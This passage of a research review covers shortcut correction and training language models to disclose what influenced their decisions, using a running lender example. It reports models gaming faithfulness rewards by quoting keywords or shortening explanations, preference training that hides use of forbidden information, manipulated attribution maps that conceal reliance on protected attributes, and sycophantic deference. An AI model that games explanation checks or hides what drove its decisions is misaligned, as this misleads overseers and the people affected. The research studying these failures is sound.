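The penalty worked well in experiments by Ross and colleagues. They used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner, and during training the shade of the square revealed the correct digit. The network scored 55% when the shades were random, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. Penalising reliance on the squares restored its accuracy to 96%. They also added flower measurements to medical data on breast tumours. The accuracy of a network trained on the combined data fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower columns from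 the test data. With the penalty, its accuracy was almost the same with or without those columns.

Researchers usually choose λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data, but that data often contains the same shortcut, so a model can score well by using it. Ross and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the two terms instead. If λ₁ is far too high, the prediction error has little effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

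### Comparing the two routes

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods, including CAIPI's counterexamples and the penalty from Ross and colleagues. An uncorrected network scored 78.9% on digits with squares in the corners. With every training image annotated, CAIPI and the penalty each raised the score to about 99%.

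The penalty needed only a few dozen corrections, while counterexamples needed far more. It was also less affected by careless marking. When the simulated annotator marked only the top half of each square, accuracy still reached 98.5% with the penalty, but only 85.6% with counterexamples, whose copies still contained half of the square.

Using counterexamples requires less access to the model than using the penalty. Anyone who can add training data and retrain can use them, with any kind of model and any explanation method. The penalty requires control over the loss and a model whose slopes the developer can compute. A lender that rents its model from a supplier might be allowed to submit new examples but probably couldn't change the loss. But counterexamples take up storage, and Teso and colleagues note that a penalty can make training faster, especially for large models.

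The two routes also change different things. Counterexamples break the link between the feature and the right answer in the data, so a model that keeps using the feature makes more mistakes. The penalty changes a measurement of the model's sensitivity, and it changes the model's behaviour only to the extent that the measurement reflects that behaviour. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the square each explanation highlighted. With the penalty, the figure fell from 23% to zero for the explanation method used in training, and from 60% to 32% for LIME, which was not used in training.

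Rewarding a model for using the right features, instead of penalising it for using the wrong ones, can fail altogether, because the model can use the right features and still rely on the wrong ones. On clothing pictures with the same kind of squares, a reward-based method left accuracy at 58%, where it had started, while the penalty raised it to 89%.

### An experiment with planted shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether such training changes what a model relies on or mainly how its explanations look. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained models to identify which of ten kinds of clothing each image showed. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases. They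 kept this link in one set of test images and assigned the shortcuts at random in another.

Uncorrected models used the shortcuts. As the link grew stronger, they scored better on images that kept it and worse on images with random shortcuts. The researchers then tried four corrections, all using the item's outline as the right evidence.

| Correction | What it adds to training | Accuracy with random shortcuts | Match between explanation and item |
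|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Copies that show only the item | Clearest gains | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | Copies with the item covered, on which the model should favour no class | Rarely improved | No consistent change |
| Invariance | A penalty for attribution outside the item | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |
| Alignment | A penalty for attribution that doesn't match the item's outline | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |

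Data augmentation with the altered copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the attribution penalties raised it by at most 1.6. The researchers had chosen the strength of each correction by its accuracy with random shortcuts, so the penalties had a fair chance to raise accuracy. But the penalties improved the explanations far more than augmentation did. They increased *importance mass*, the share of the total attribution that falls on the item, by up to 14 points on average.

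To see what the models relied on, the researchers showed them images with only the item or only the shortcut. Training on the item alone shifted models towards the item when the shortcut was a square or a strongly linked background. It had much less effect when the shortcut was the tint, because the tint also covers the item and so remains when the rest of the image is removed. The attribution penalties were more competitive on the tint, though their gains were still small.

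The improvement in explanations also depended on the method used to produce them. It was strongest for methods that use gradients, as the training penalty did, and weaker and less consistent for LIME and other methods that alter the input and observe how the output changes.

Finally, the researchers tested faithfulness by altering pixels in the order each explanation ranked them. If an explanation is faithful, altering the top-ranked pixels should soon change the prediction, and altering the lowest-ranked ones should not. Neither type of correction reliably improved this score. In one case, after all four corrections were applied, a model trained with squares that indicated the correct class 95% of the time became more accurate with random shortcuts and relied more on the item. Its explanations also pointed to the item, but they became less faithful. The researchers interpreted this to mean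 that the explanations' focus had shifted towards the item more than the model's reliance had. Before the correction, an explanation that pointed to the square could be highly faithful because the model was using the square.

Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. They don't reject attribution penalties altogether, and they cite a crack-detection study in which such training helped because the target explanations came from the physics of stress around the crack. Their own experiments used artificial images and only one attribution method in training, but a second type of network showed the same overall pattern.

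### What a corrected heat map is worth

A *heat map* is an attribution drawn over an image, with the most important areas in the brightest colours. The 2026 results are a strong reason not to conclude that a correction worked just by comparing the maps from before and after it, and older work on medical images supports those results. Viviano and colleagues trained networks with outlines that experts had drawn around the relevant anatomy. This helped when the test images differed from the training images, but the networks whose maps best matched the outlines were not reliably the most accurate. In a simpler task, a network trained with scrambled backgrounds did not use a misleading marker to classify images, even though its map still highlighted the marker.

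Friedrich and colleagues found a similar gap in photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches beside the lesion could give away the diagnosis. One penalty cut the share of the patches highlighted in the network's maps from 35% to 1%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Accuracy could have stayed the same even if the network had stopped using the patches, because the test set excluded images with patches and probably contained other shortcuts. After a penalty for the patches, a network's map revealed one such shortcut by highlighting the dark corners of the photographs, which nobody had marked.

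A company could also deliberately produce an attribution map that hides the evidence its model relies on. According to *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020), earlier research showed that many standard explanation methods can be manipulated to hide the importance of a protected attribute, such as sex or race, with little change to the model's output. A lender whose model relies on postcodes could hide this in the same way, showing a regulator a postcode attribution close to zero.

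A corrected attribution shows only that the explanation has changed, so the lender should test the model separately. It can repeat the postcode swap on a sample of old applications and count how many decisions change. It can also blank out everything except the postcode and see whether the model still predicts who repaid. If the model does so better than chance, it is still using the postcode.

The postcode is relatively easy to deal with. Like the square in the corner, it is separate from the rest of the input, so the lender can shuffle it in the training data or delete it. Substitutes such as the applicant's branch or employer are harder, because some of them may also be legitimate evidence about her finances. In that respect they resemble the tint, the shortcut that augmentation handled worst. The lender would have to include these substitutes in its swaps, alone and in combination.

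The corrected model may also score worse on the lender's own records. In the 2026 study, models that improved on images with random shortcuts often did worse on images that kept the link, because using the link still helped there. If postcodes helped predict past repayments, a model that ignores them will probably predict those repayments less well. The lender should decide before retraining how much accuracy it is willing to give up, or its managers may see the lower score and put the postcode back.

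## Training a model to disclose what influenced its decision

Removing the postcode's influence doesn't make the lender's refusal letters accurate. Some other fact will now decide each application, and the model may still cite income because most refusal letters do. Staff can't write a set of correct letters in advance, because a faithful explanation depends on what influenced the particular model. As Cheah and colleagues point out, a phrase that decides one model's answer can be irrelevant to another's.

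The training signal has to come from experiments on the model. Developers change an input, see whether the decision changes, and use the result to score an explanation or write a better one.

### Rewarding a mention only when the phrase mattered

Cheah and colleagues use the simplest version of this experiment:

1. A program runs the model on a question and records its answer.
2. It inserts a phrase into the question and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the phrase counts as influential.
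3. The model explains its second answer, and the program searches the explanation for the phrase.
4. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential phrase or omits one that had no influence. Otherwise it earns 0.

In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model must choose what Remy will want to do next. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose giving directions in an organized fashion. When the program inserted the odd word "tutorially" before "organized", the model switched its answer to making sure the directions were accurate. Its explanation did not mention the inserted word, so it received no credit.

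Some of the inserted phrases were random words, and others were opinions that favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". The researchers trained Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each with eight billion parameters, on one kind of phrase at a time. The model wrote 16 explanations for each decision, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The decision was already fixed when the model wrote them, so the reward directly applied only to the explanations.

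### Why agreement is a poor score

Suppose the lender's analysts add the phrase "recently moved house" to 1,000 old applications and compare the model's decisions and letters with and without it.

| | Letter mentions the phrase | Letter omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase changes the decision | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Phrase changes nothing | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The letters agree with the experiment in 870 cases, or 87%. But a model that never mentioned the phrase would score 80%, because it would be right about all 800 cases in which the phrase changed nothing.

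*Phi-CCT* avoids this problem by measuring the correlation between influence and mention across the whole dataset. A score of 1 means that the explanations mention the phrase exactly when it mattered, and 0 means that mentions carry no information about influence. For the lender's letters the formula gives:

φ = (150 × 720 − 50 × 80) / √(200 × 800 × 230 × 770) ≈ 0.62

The silent model's mentions never vary, so the numerator and denominator of this fraction are both zero. Cheah and colleagues treat such a fixed strategy as having no correlation.

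The *G-mean* is another measure on which a model can't score well by staying silent. It multiplies the share of influential cases in which the letter mentions the phrase (150 of 200, or 75%) by the share of other cases in which it does not (720 of 800, or 90%), then takes the square root. The lender's letters score √(0.75 × 0.90), or about 0.82, and the silent model scores zero.

Class balance matters even more during training, because the reward for each explanation is plain agreement. On the lender's data, silence would earn an average reward of 0.80, only slightly less than the 0.87 for the far more informative letters. With equal numbers of influential and uninfluential phrases, silence would earn 0.50, while letters with the same 75% and 90% rates would earn about 0.83. Cheah and colleagues balanced their datasets this way. Balancing would also raise phi from 0.62 to 0.66 for the same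 letters but leave the G-mean unchanged, so phi scores from datasets with different balances are not strictly comparable.

### Detecting an influence without disclosing it

Before rewarding explanations, Cheah and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on a narrower task. The model saw a question with and without the phrase and learned to answer yes or no when asked whether the phrase had changed its decision. On test questions, the correlation between Qwen3's answers and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. (The paper's text and tables disagree about Llama's scores.)

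This skill did not carry over to explanations. When the researchers asked the trained models to explain a decision, the models mostly failed to mention the phrases that had changed it, and often wrote something generic, such as that the word had no effect. A loan applicant needs the model to state the reason unprompted, because she doesn't know to ask about her postcode.

Reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves worked much better. The table gives the Phi-CCT scores for models trained and tested on the same kind of phrase.

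| Model | Inserted phrase | Before training | After training | After training, on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 | Random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 | Opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 | Opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The unseen tasks were a test of common sense and a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. Disclosure of opinions carried over to them, and did so very well for Qwen3. Disclosure of random words barely carried over, with scores close to zero and margins of error of about 0.07. Training on one kind of phrase also did little to improve disclosure of the other. The largest gain on test questions was in Llama's disclosure of random words, which rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on opinions. The paper's text attributes the 0.18 to training on random words and testing on opinions,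 but its table gives 0.06 for that.

### How a model could game the reward

A scoring program can give a model higher scores even if its explanations haven't improved. Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways this could happen. The model could copy large parts of the question so that its explanation would contain the phrase, but they found no significant increase in copying. It could also write less to avoid mentioning a phrase by mistake. Explanations did get shorter, particularly when they did not mention the phrase. Shorter explanations can be more accurate about the phrase and still leave out context that a reader needs.

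The published examples show another weakness, in how a mention is defined. After training, Llama still answered that Remy would make sure the directions were accurate. Its explanation was that Remy would give them directly, without worrying whether they were accurate or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This contradicts the answer and does not indicate that the inserted word changed it, but the explanation earned the full reward because it contained the word. Qwen3's explanation for a different question referred to "the idea of smiling", and the program did not count this as a mention of the inserted word "smilingly". Some of the measured gain may therefore come from models quoting the exact word more often.

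With the same check, the lender would reward a letter that read "We considered your postcode, but your income was too low." To avoid this, the lender would need a human reader or a judge model to confirm that the letter gives the postcode as a reason for the refusal.

Training can also change which phrases influence the model's decisions. Cheah and colleagues identified the influential phrases once, before training, and kept those labels throughout. If a phrase stops affecting the decision during training, the reward would teach the model to disclose an influence that no longer exists. The scores could also rise because the model's decisions shift towards matching the old labels. The researchers acknowledge this but did not measure the shift. The lender should repeat its swaps during training, although each repeat requires running the model on thousands of applications again.

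### Rewarding reasoning that lets a reader predict the model

Searching for a word works only if the developer knows which word to look for. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability as the reward instead, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) does in its own training objective. They ask whether someone who has read the model's chain of thought can predict its answer to a changed question. Their method has five steps:

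1. *Make pairs of questions.* In one version, a program adds a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B. The counterfactual is the same question without the cue. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
2. *Run the model on both questions.* The developers record its reasoning on the original question and its answers to both.
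3. *Test the reasoning.* Another language model, the simulator, reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, for comparison.
4. *Rewrite the failures.* If the reasoning misled the simulator, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, for instance to admit that the cue decided the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
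5. *Train on the results.* Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely. The developers then repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds.

The loss in the fifth step is:

L = −R · log p(faithful) − λ · R · log(1 − p(unfaithful) + ε)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning together with its answer. The first term falls as the faithful version becomes more likely, and the second falls as the unfaithful version becomes less likely. λ is 0.4, so unfaithful examples count for less than faithful ones, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight R rises to 5 when the reasoning determined whether the prediction was right or wrong.

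In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which their husband had been saving, and adds that they think it wasn't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with them. Before training, it reasoned that eating the donut was minor and perhaps rude. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. The simulator could now predict that the model would give the opposite answer if the user had no opinion. The model is still just as deferential, because the method doesn't specify which evidence a model should use. A lender's model trained this way might keep refusing people because of their postcodes, while disclosing that reason each time.

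### How much the reasoning improved

Training raised the simulator's G-mean for detecting a cue's influence by about 35 points on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions, about logic, ethics and law. Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer to a logic question. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Predictions made without the reasoning hardly changed, so the improvement came from what the model wrote.

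Prompting achieved much less than training. Hase and Potts asked a large Qwen3 model for exhaustive reasoning, for general principles and for faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. The best prompt, which described the simulation test itself, raised the G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, a prompt that guided models with a rationale led them to propose smaller edits that matched human judgements better but were less faithful.

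On the related questions written by a language model, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points. In two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, since predictions made without the reasoning also improved. There was no gain on MMLU. A further experiment, in which Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual, suggests why. The model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen, so it could only guess which cue to discuss. An explanation can't cover every change someone might make to the input, and the model doesn't know which changes the simulator will ask about.

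The method also largely failed on cues that count against an answer, such as a fake programmer's comment marking one option as incorrect. The G-mean for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while for cues in favour of an answer it rose from 34% to 72%. The model had trained on the same four cues, so unfamiliarity can't explain the failure. It learned the training examples perfectly but did not generalise to new questions. Hase and Potts connect this with earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly. The failure could matter for loan refusal letters, which mostly concern evidence against approval, though the study did not test loan decisions.

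Rewriting was a better source of good examples than waiting for the model to produce them. With rewriting, the G-mean on MMLU cues reached 78% after two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten. On cues the model had not trained on, the version with rewriting reached 81% and the version without it stalled at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it almost unchanged. But rewriting depends on knowing what the model should admit. It succeeded nearly every time with cues but only 70% to 80% of the time with the related questions, so for those the researchers also drew 16 samples of reasoning per question.

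With a weight above 5, this reward can teach the model to follow cues more often, because the examples with the greatest weight are mostly those in which it followed a cue and admitted it. Hase and Potts tracked how often cues changed the answers and found that a weight of 5 kept the rate roughly constant in sufficiently large models. The lender would need to track this rate too, because its model could earn more reward for honest letters by letting postcodes decide more cases. The training also reduced accuracy by one or two points in most experiments.

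### When the simulator doesn't need the explanation

A simulator can predict a model's decision correctly without relying on the explanation. If the lender's simulator is told that someone earns £28,000 and wants to borrow £10,000, it might predict a refusal from general knowledge about loans. A letter that falsely gave income as the reason would then be scored as if it had helped the simulator make that prediction.

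In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, so a model that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% with only a task description and the class names. Adding explanations usually changed few of their predictions. The explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

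Replacing the class names with labels like "Class 1" did not solve the problem. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for, and it beat every real concept-based method. They recommend oversampling the classifier's errors and always including such a dummy explanation for comparison.

As precautions, Hase and Potts compare predictions made with and without the reasoning, and they keep only those related questions on which the simulator's own answer differs from the model's. The lender could similarly test its letters on decisions that would surprise an experienced loan officer.

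### Training on explanations built from experiments

Supervised fine-tuning can improve disclosure if the training examples are themselves explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built such examples by blanking out one word of a text at a time. The influence of word w on the model's own answer is:

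I(w) = p(answer | text) − p(answer | text with w blanked out)

If a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative, "hate" will probably have the highest score. The researchers used the highest-scoring word to make three kinds of explanation: one names the word, one repeats the sentence with the word blanked out, and one replaces it with a word that should reverse the answer, such as "love". After training, they applied the edit from each new explanation and checked whether the model's answer changed.

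For the larger of the two models, the share of explanations that passed this check on sentiment questions rose from 14% to 26% when the explanation named a word, from 11% to 20% when it blanked the word out, and from 30% to 60% when it replaced the word. Scores fell for a few other combinations of model, task and explanation style. Training the same models on correct answers, without explanations, mostly did not help. The scores are low partly because a single word often doesn't decide the answer. Even the constructed explanations that named the top word passed only about 30% of the time.

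Doi and colleagues trained their models by having them write explanations, so the models learned to write better ones. This probably explains why the results differ from those of Cheah and colleagues' yes-or-no training.

Other researchers train a separate model to do the explaining. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to reward models. The explainer is given two answers and proposes a feature that might account for the difference in their scores. A program then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal succeeds if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. Preference training on these successes and failures raised the explainer's success rate from 32% to 48% for one reward model, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

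### Describing what happens inside the model

Besides the experiments that deleted a hint from a prompt, Li and colleagues trained explainers on two experiments involving a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. In one, the explainer received a pattern of activation and learned to describe the text that produces it, such as city names. In the other, the researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what it would become.

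Before training, Qwen3 got the whole prediction right in 5% of the activation swaps and 9% of the hint deletions. It predicted that deleting a hint would change the answer in fewer than one case in ten, although about half of the answers changed. After training, it got 64% and 83% right. A Llama model of the same size, trained on the same facts about Qwen3, reached 54% and 58%. Li and colleagues infer that a model has some *privileged access*, which is information about its own workings that helps it explain itself better than another model can. A small Llama model also described its own activation patterns better than a much larger Llama model described them.

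These explanations would mean nothing to a loan applicant, but they could help the lender's engineers find where the postcode enters the computation. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes settings someone should still check such explanations with direct experiments.

### What carries over to new tasks

The lender can't train on every fact that might influence a decision, so it needs the model to disclose facts that weren't included in training. The evidence that disclosure extends this way is mixed. Hase and Potts trained a smaller OpenAI model on MMLU cues and found gains of 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, including medical exam questions. Disclosure also extended to unseen cues, especially in larger models. G-mean on these cues rose from 35% to 70% for the largest Qwen3 model and from 35% to 61% for the smallest. But the researchers saw no transfer between cues and the related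 questions.

In Doi and colleagues' experiments, only explanations that named a word improved reliably on unseen tasks, by 4 to 7 percentage points when the training task was sentiment. *CASE* (2026) tested several existing ways of fine-tuning models for faithful reasoning and concluded that the gains did not transfer reliably between datasets. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) had a better result with a different training method. Models trained on maths questions without wrong hints kept revealing the influence of such hints in their reasoning, but they still followed the hints about as often as ordinarily trained models.

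Most of these experiments use planted phrases, which are easier to study than the influences that arise in ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues collected more natural examples with a pipeline called CHIVE. It runs a model on real user conversations, finds an unexpected behaviour and has an investigating model test between 5 and 15 edits to the prompt, at a cost of about one or two dollars per behaviour. They used the results to train two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. This ability carried over to new conversations, a new source of prompts and planted hints, none of which had appeared in the training data. The trained models came close to the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts and is much stronger than the smaller Qwen model.

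Training the models to write open-ended explanations was less successful. The larger model improved from 59% to 68% at attributing an answer to a planted hint, but the smaller one did not improve. On new behaviours, the trained explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A refusal letter is an open-ended explanation, so the lender should expect results closer to these than to the yes-or-no results. It could vary the facts it swaps in training and reserve some, such as the applicant's employer, for testing.

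### What a change in behaviour cannot reveal

Changing the postcode in an application can show that the decision depended on it, but not how the model used it. One model might use the postcode to estimate house prices and another to estimate the applicant's ethnicity, and both would pass the same disclosure test.

A swap can also miss a cause. Suppose an applicant's low income and her postcode are each enough for a refusal. Changing only one doesn't alter the decision, so the test marks both as uninfluential, and the reward discourages the model from mentioning either in the letter. Changing facts in pairs would catch this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

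It is also unclear where a correct self-explanation comes from. A model could report an influence because the report draws on the same computation as the decision, or because training has taught it a general fact about itself. Researchers can test this by training a second model on the same data and checking whether it predicts the first model's behaviour as well as the first model does. If the first model does better, this suggests it has privileged access to itself. Li and colleagues found such access, but Karvonen and colleagues did not. In their study of two models trained on the same data, neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

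In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices according to random preferences, such as how much weight to give each feature of a product, so that the models couldn't guess the weights from common sense. The models' reports of their weights still correlated with the weights that drove their choices, at about 0.5, and training on accurate reports raised this to about 0.75. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that the training may have stored a description of the preferences, which the model then retrieves without monitoring its decisions.

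Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence inside the model. They trained a Qwen3 model on the choices of 100 fictitious characters but never trained it to report their preferences. Partway through training, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. That match rose to 0.83 later in training. The researchers therefore had two versions of the model that both made good choices, but only the later one reported accurately.

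Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models on these two versions and estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two tasks relied on more similar components in the accurate reporters (average similarity 0.34) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). In the accurate reporters, both tasks also depended most on the same layer, while in the inaccurate reporters the choices depended most on a later layer than the reports did. This suggests that the accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices, which comparing outputs could not have established. The setting was narrow, with simple numerical preferences, and nobody has yet found the pattern in a model that writes refusal letters.

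The lender doesn't need such evidence as long as it can rerun an application with a different postcode. Karvonen and colleagues note that self-explanations would be most valuable where a clean rerun isn't possible, for example when developers want to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

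## Training explanations on readers' preferences and decisions

Even when a letter correctly names the postcode, the applicant may misunderstand it or not know what to do next. The lender can learn this only from readers. Training on their feedback will produce more of whatever it rewards, so it matters what the lender asks them.

### Five kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What it measures | What it costs | How it can mislead |
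|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as 4 out of 5 for clarity | The reader's impression | A few seconds after reading | A fluent false explanation can score well, and people use the scale differently |
| Choice between two versions | Which version the reader likes more | Reading both versions | Both may be bad, and readers may favour the longer one |
| Edit | What the reader would have written instead | Several minutes of a capable writer's time | The editor may not know what drove the decision |
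| Comment | A specific problem the reader noticed | Writing time, plus someone to interpret it | Comments are hard to turn into scores, and few readers leave them |
| Decision made after reading | Whether the reader acts correctly | A realistic task with a known right answer | A false explanation can lead to a correct decision |

Each kind of feedback enters training differently. A rating can serve directly as a reward. An edited letter can become an example for supervised fine-tuning, or the preferred version in a pair with the original. A comment such as "I don't know what I'm supposed to do now" first has to become an edit or a rule. All of these change the text, whereas marking an input as irrelevant changes the evidence the model uses.

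Developers usually use readers' choices to train a reward model, which scores explanations. A standard version, called the Bradley–Terry model, gives each explanation a score s and assumes that the probability of a reader choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). If A scores 0.5 higher than B, the model predicts that a reader will choose A about 62% of the time, regardless of whether either explanation is true.

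Having people read explanations and make decisions need not cost much more than having them read explanations and state preferences. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, paid each participant $5 for 20 test decisions and some questionnaires, or about 25 cents a decision. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, used unpaid volunteers and collected 18,891 preference choices from 1,819 people (about ten each) and 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people (about nine each). Finding tasks for which someone already knows the right answer is harder than collecting the decisions.

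### Liking an explanation and deciding well

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether a pictured meal exceeded a given fat content. A simulated AI made recommendations and explained them either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted them more. But when the recommendation was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% of the time with the lists. Training on their preferences would have favoured the ingredient lists, even though they made errors harder to catch.

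In a separate experiment, the researchers asked people only to predict what the AI would decide, a test of simulatability. People predicted correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and this time most preferred the similar meals. So neither result showed which explanation would help someone making the decision. The researchers suspect that predicting the AI's decisions forces people to study its explanations, while people making the decision themselves can skip them.

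How a system presents an explanation can matter as much as the wording. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button. When the AI had misidentified the ingredient, people who saw its explanation immediately found the right one 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people who had to choose, wait or click first and 49% for people with no AI. People who trusted the system more did worse on these questions. The obstacles made the system seem more complex. People also rated it slightly lower for trust and preference when they faced them, though those two differences could be due to chance.

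More recent experiments with language models found similar gaps. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not measurably change people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The extremely persuasive style also slowed people down.

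Explanations can raise people's confidence far more than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Ratings of clarity and ease may also partly reflect whether reasoning leads different models to the same answer. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that people rated such reasoning higher, and that this agreement between models tracked the ratings better than accuracy did. That comparison covered only four combinations of models.

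Replacing human raters with judge models doesn't solve the problem. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), language models gave high ratings to explanations that another language model had written to teach people a strategy, but learners who read them did no better than learners who worked alone. The judges didn't mark the explanations down for being long and complex. In an exploratory analysis, brief explanations by experts did help learners who started out stronger.

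Explanations that readers prefer can also improve their decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Those who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its predictions and 60% for the model alone. Participants also rated these explanations best. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, whereas a table of facts about a student isn't enough to check whether the student will pass.

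A developer therefore can't assume that preferences and decisions will agree, or that they will conflict. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* criticizes researchers for testing explanations against every criterion they can think of that doesn't take the task into account. In the lender's case, the task might be deciding whether to challenge a refusal, and the lender can measure those decisions directly.

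### What preference training does to faithfulness

Preference training can make explanations less faithful even if nobody intends it to. The people or reward model judging an explanation have only its text to go on, so they can penalise a model when the explanation discloses the use of a forbidden fact, but not when the explanation leaves it out.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested this with maths problems. They gave models the solution to each problem and told them not to use it. They also had models choose a pronoun for a person in a sentence that mentioned an occupation, and told them not to rely on gender stereotypes. To find out whether a model had used the forbidden information, they replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person", and checked whether the answer changed.

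Before any training, the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. On the maths problems, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that disclosed using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. They then trained Llama 3.1 on pairs chosen by the reward model, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

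An explanation counted as unfaithful if it left out that the forbidden information had produced the answer. When the researchers sampled 16 responses per problem and took the majority answer, the share of unfaithful explanations on the maths problems rose from 27% before training to 34% after it. On the pronoun task, the share rose from 14% to 25% with one reward model and fell to 10% with the other. So preference training usually reduced faithfulness in this study, but not always.

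To fix this, Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model the result of the experiment. Whenever removing the forbidden information changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used it, so that the reward model could penalise hidden use as well as disclosed use. This reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons. One reward model had raised the share of unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task to 25%, and the added sentence brought it down to between 8% and 12%. The effect on the maths problems was small, and in two comparisons the share rose slightly. They tested only these two tasks, both with small models and an explicit ban on the information. To use the method, a developer also has to know which information to remove.

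DPO can make explanations more faithful, as it did when He and colleagues used it with preference pairs that came from experiments. The lender could let applicants choose only between letters that have already passed the postcode-swap test, or combine their choices with a faithfulness reward like the one Cheah and colleagues used.

### Training on the decisions people make

Shu and colleagues published HD-RL in October 2026, a method that rewards explanations for leading people to correct decisions. Their main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post.

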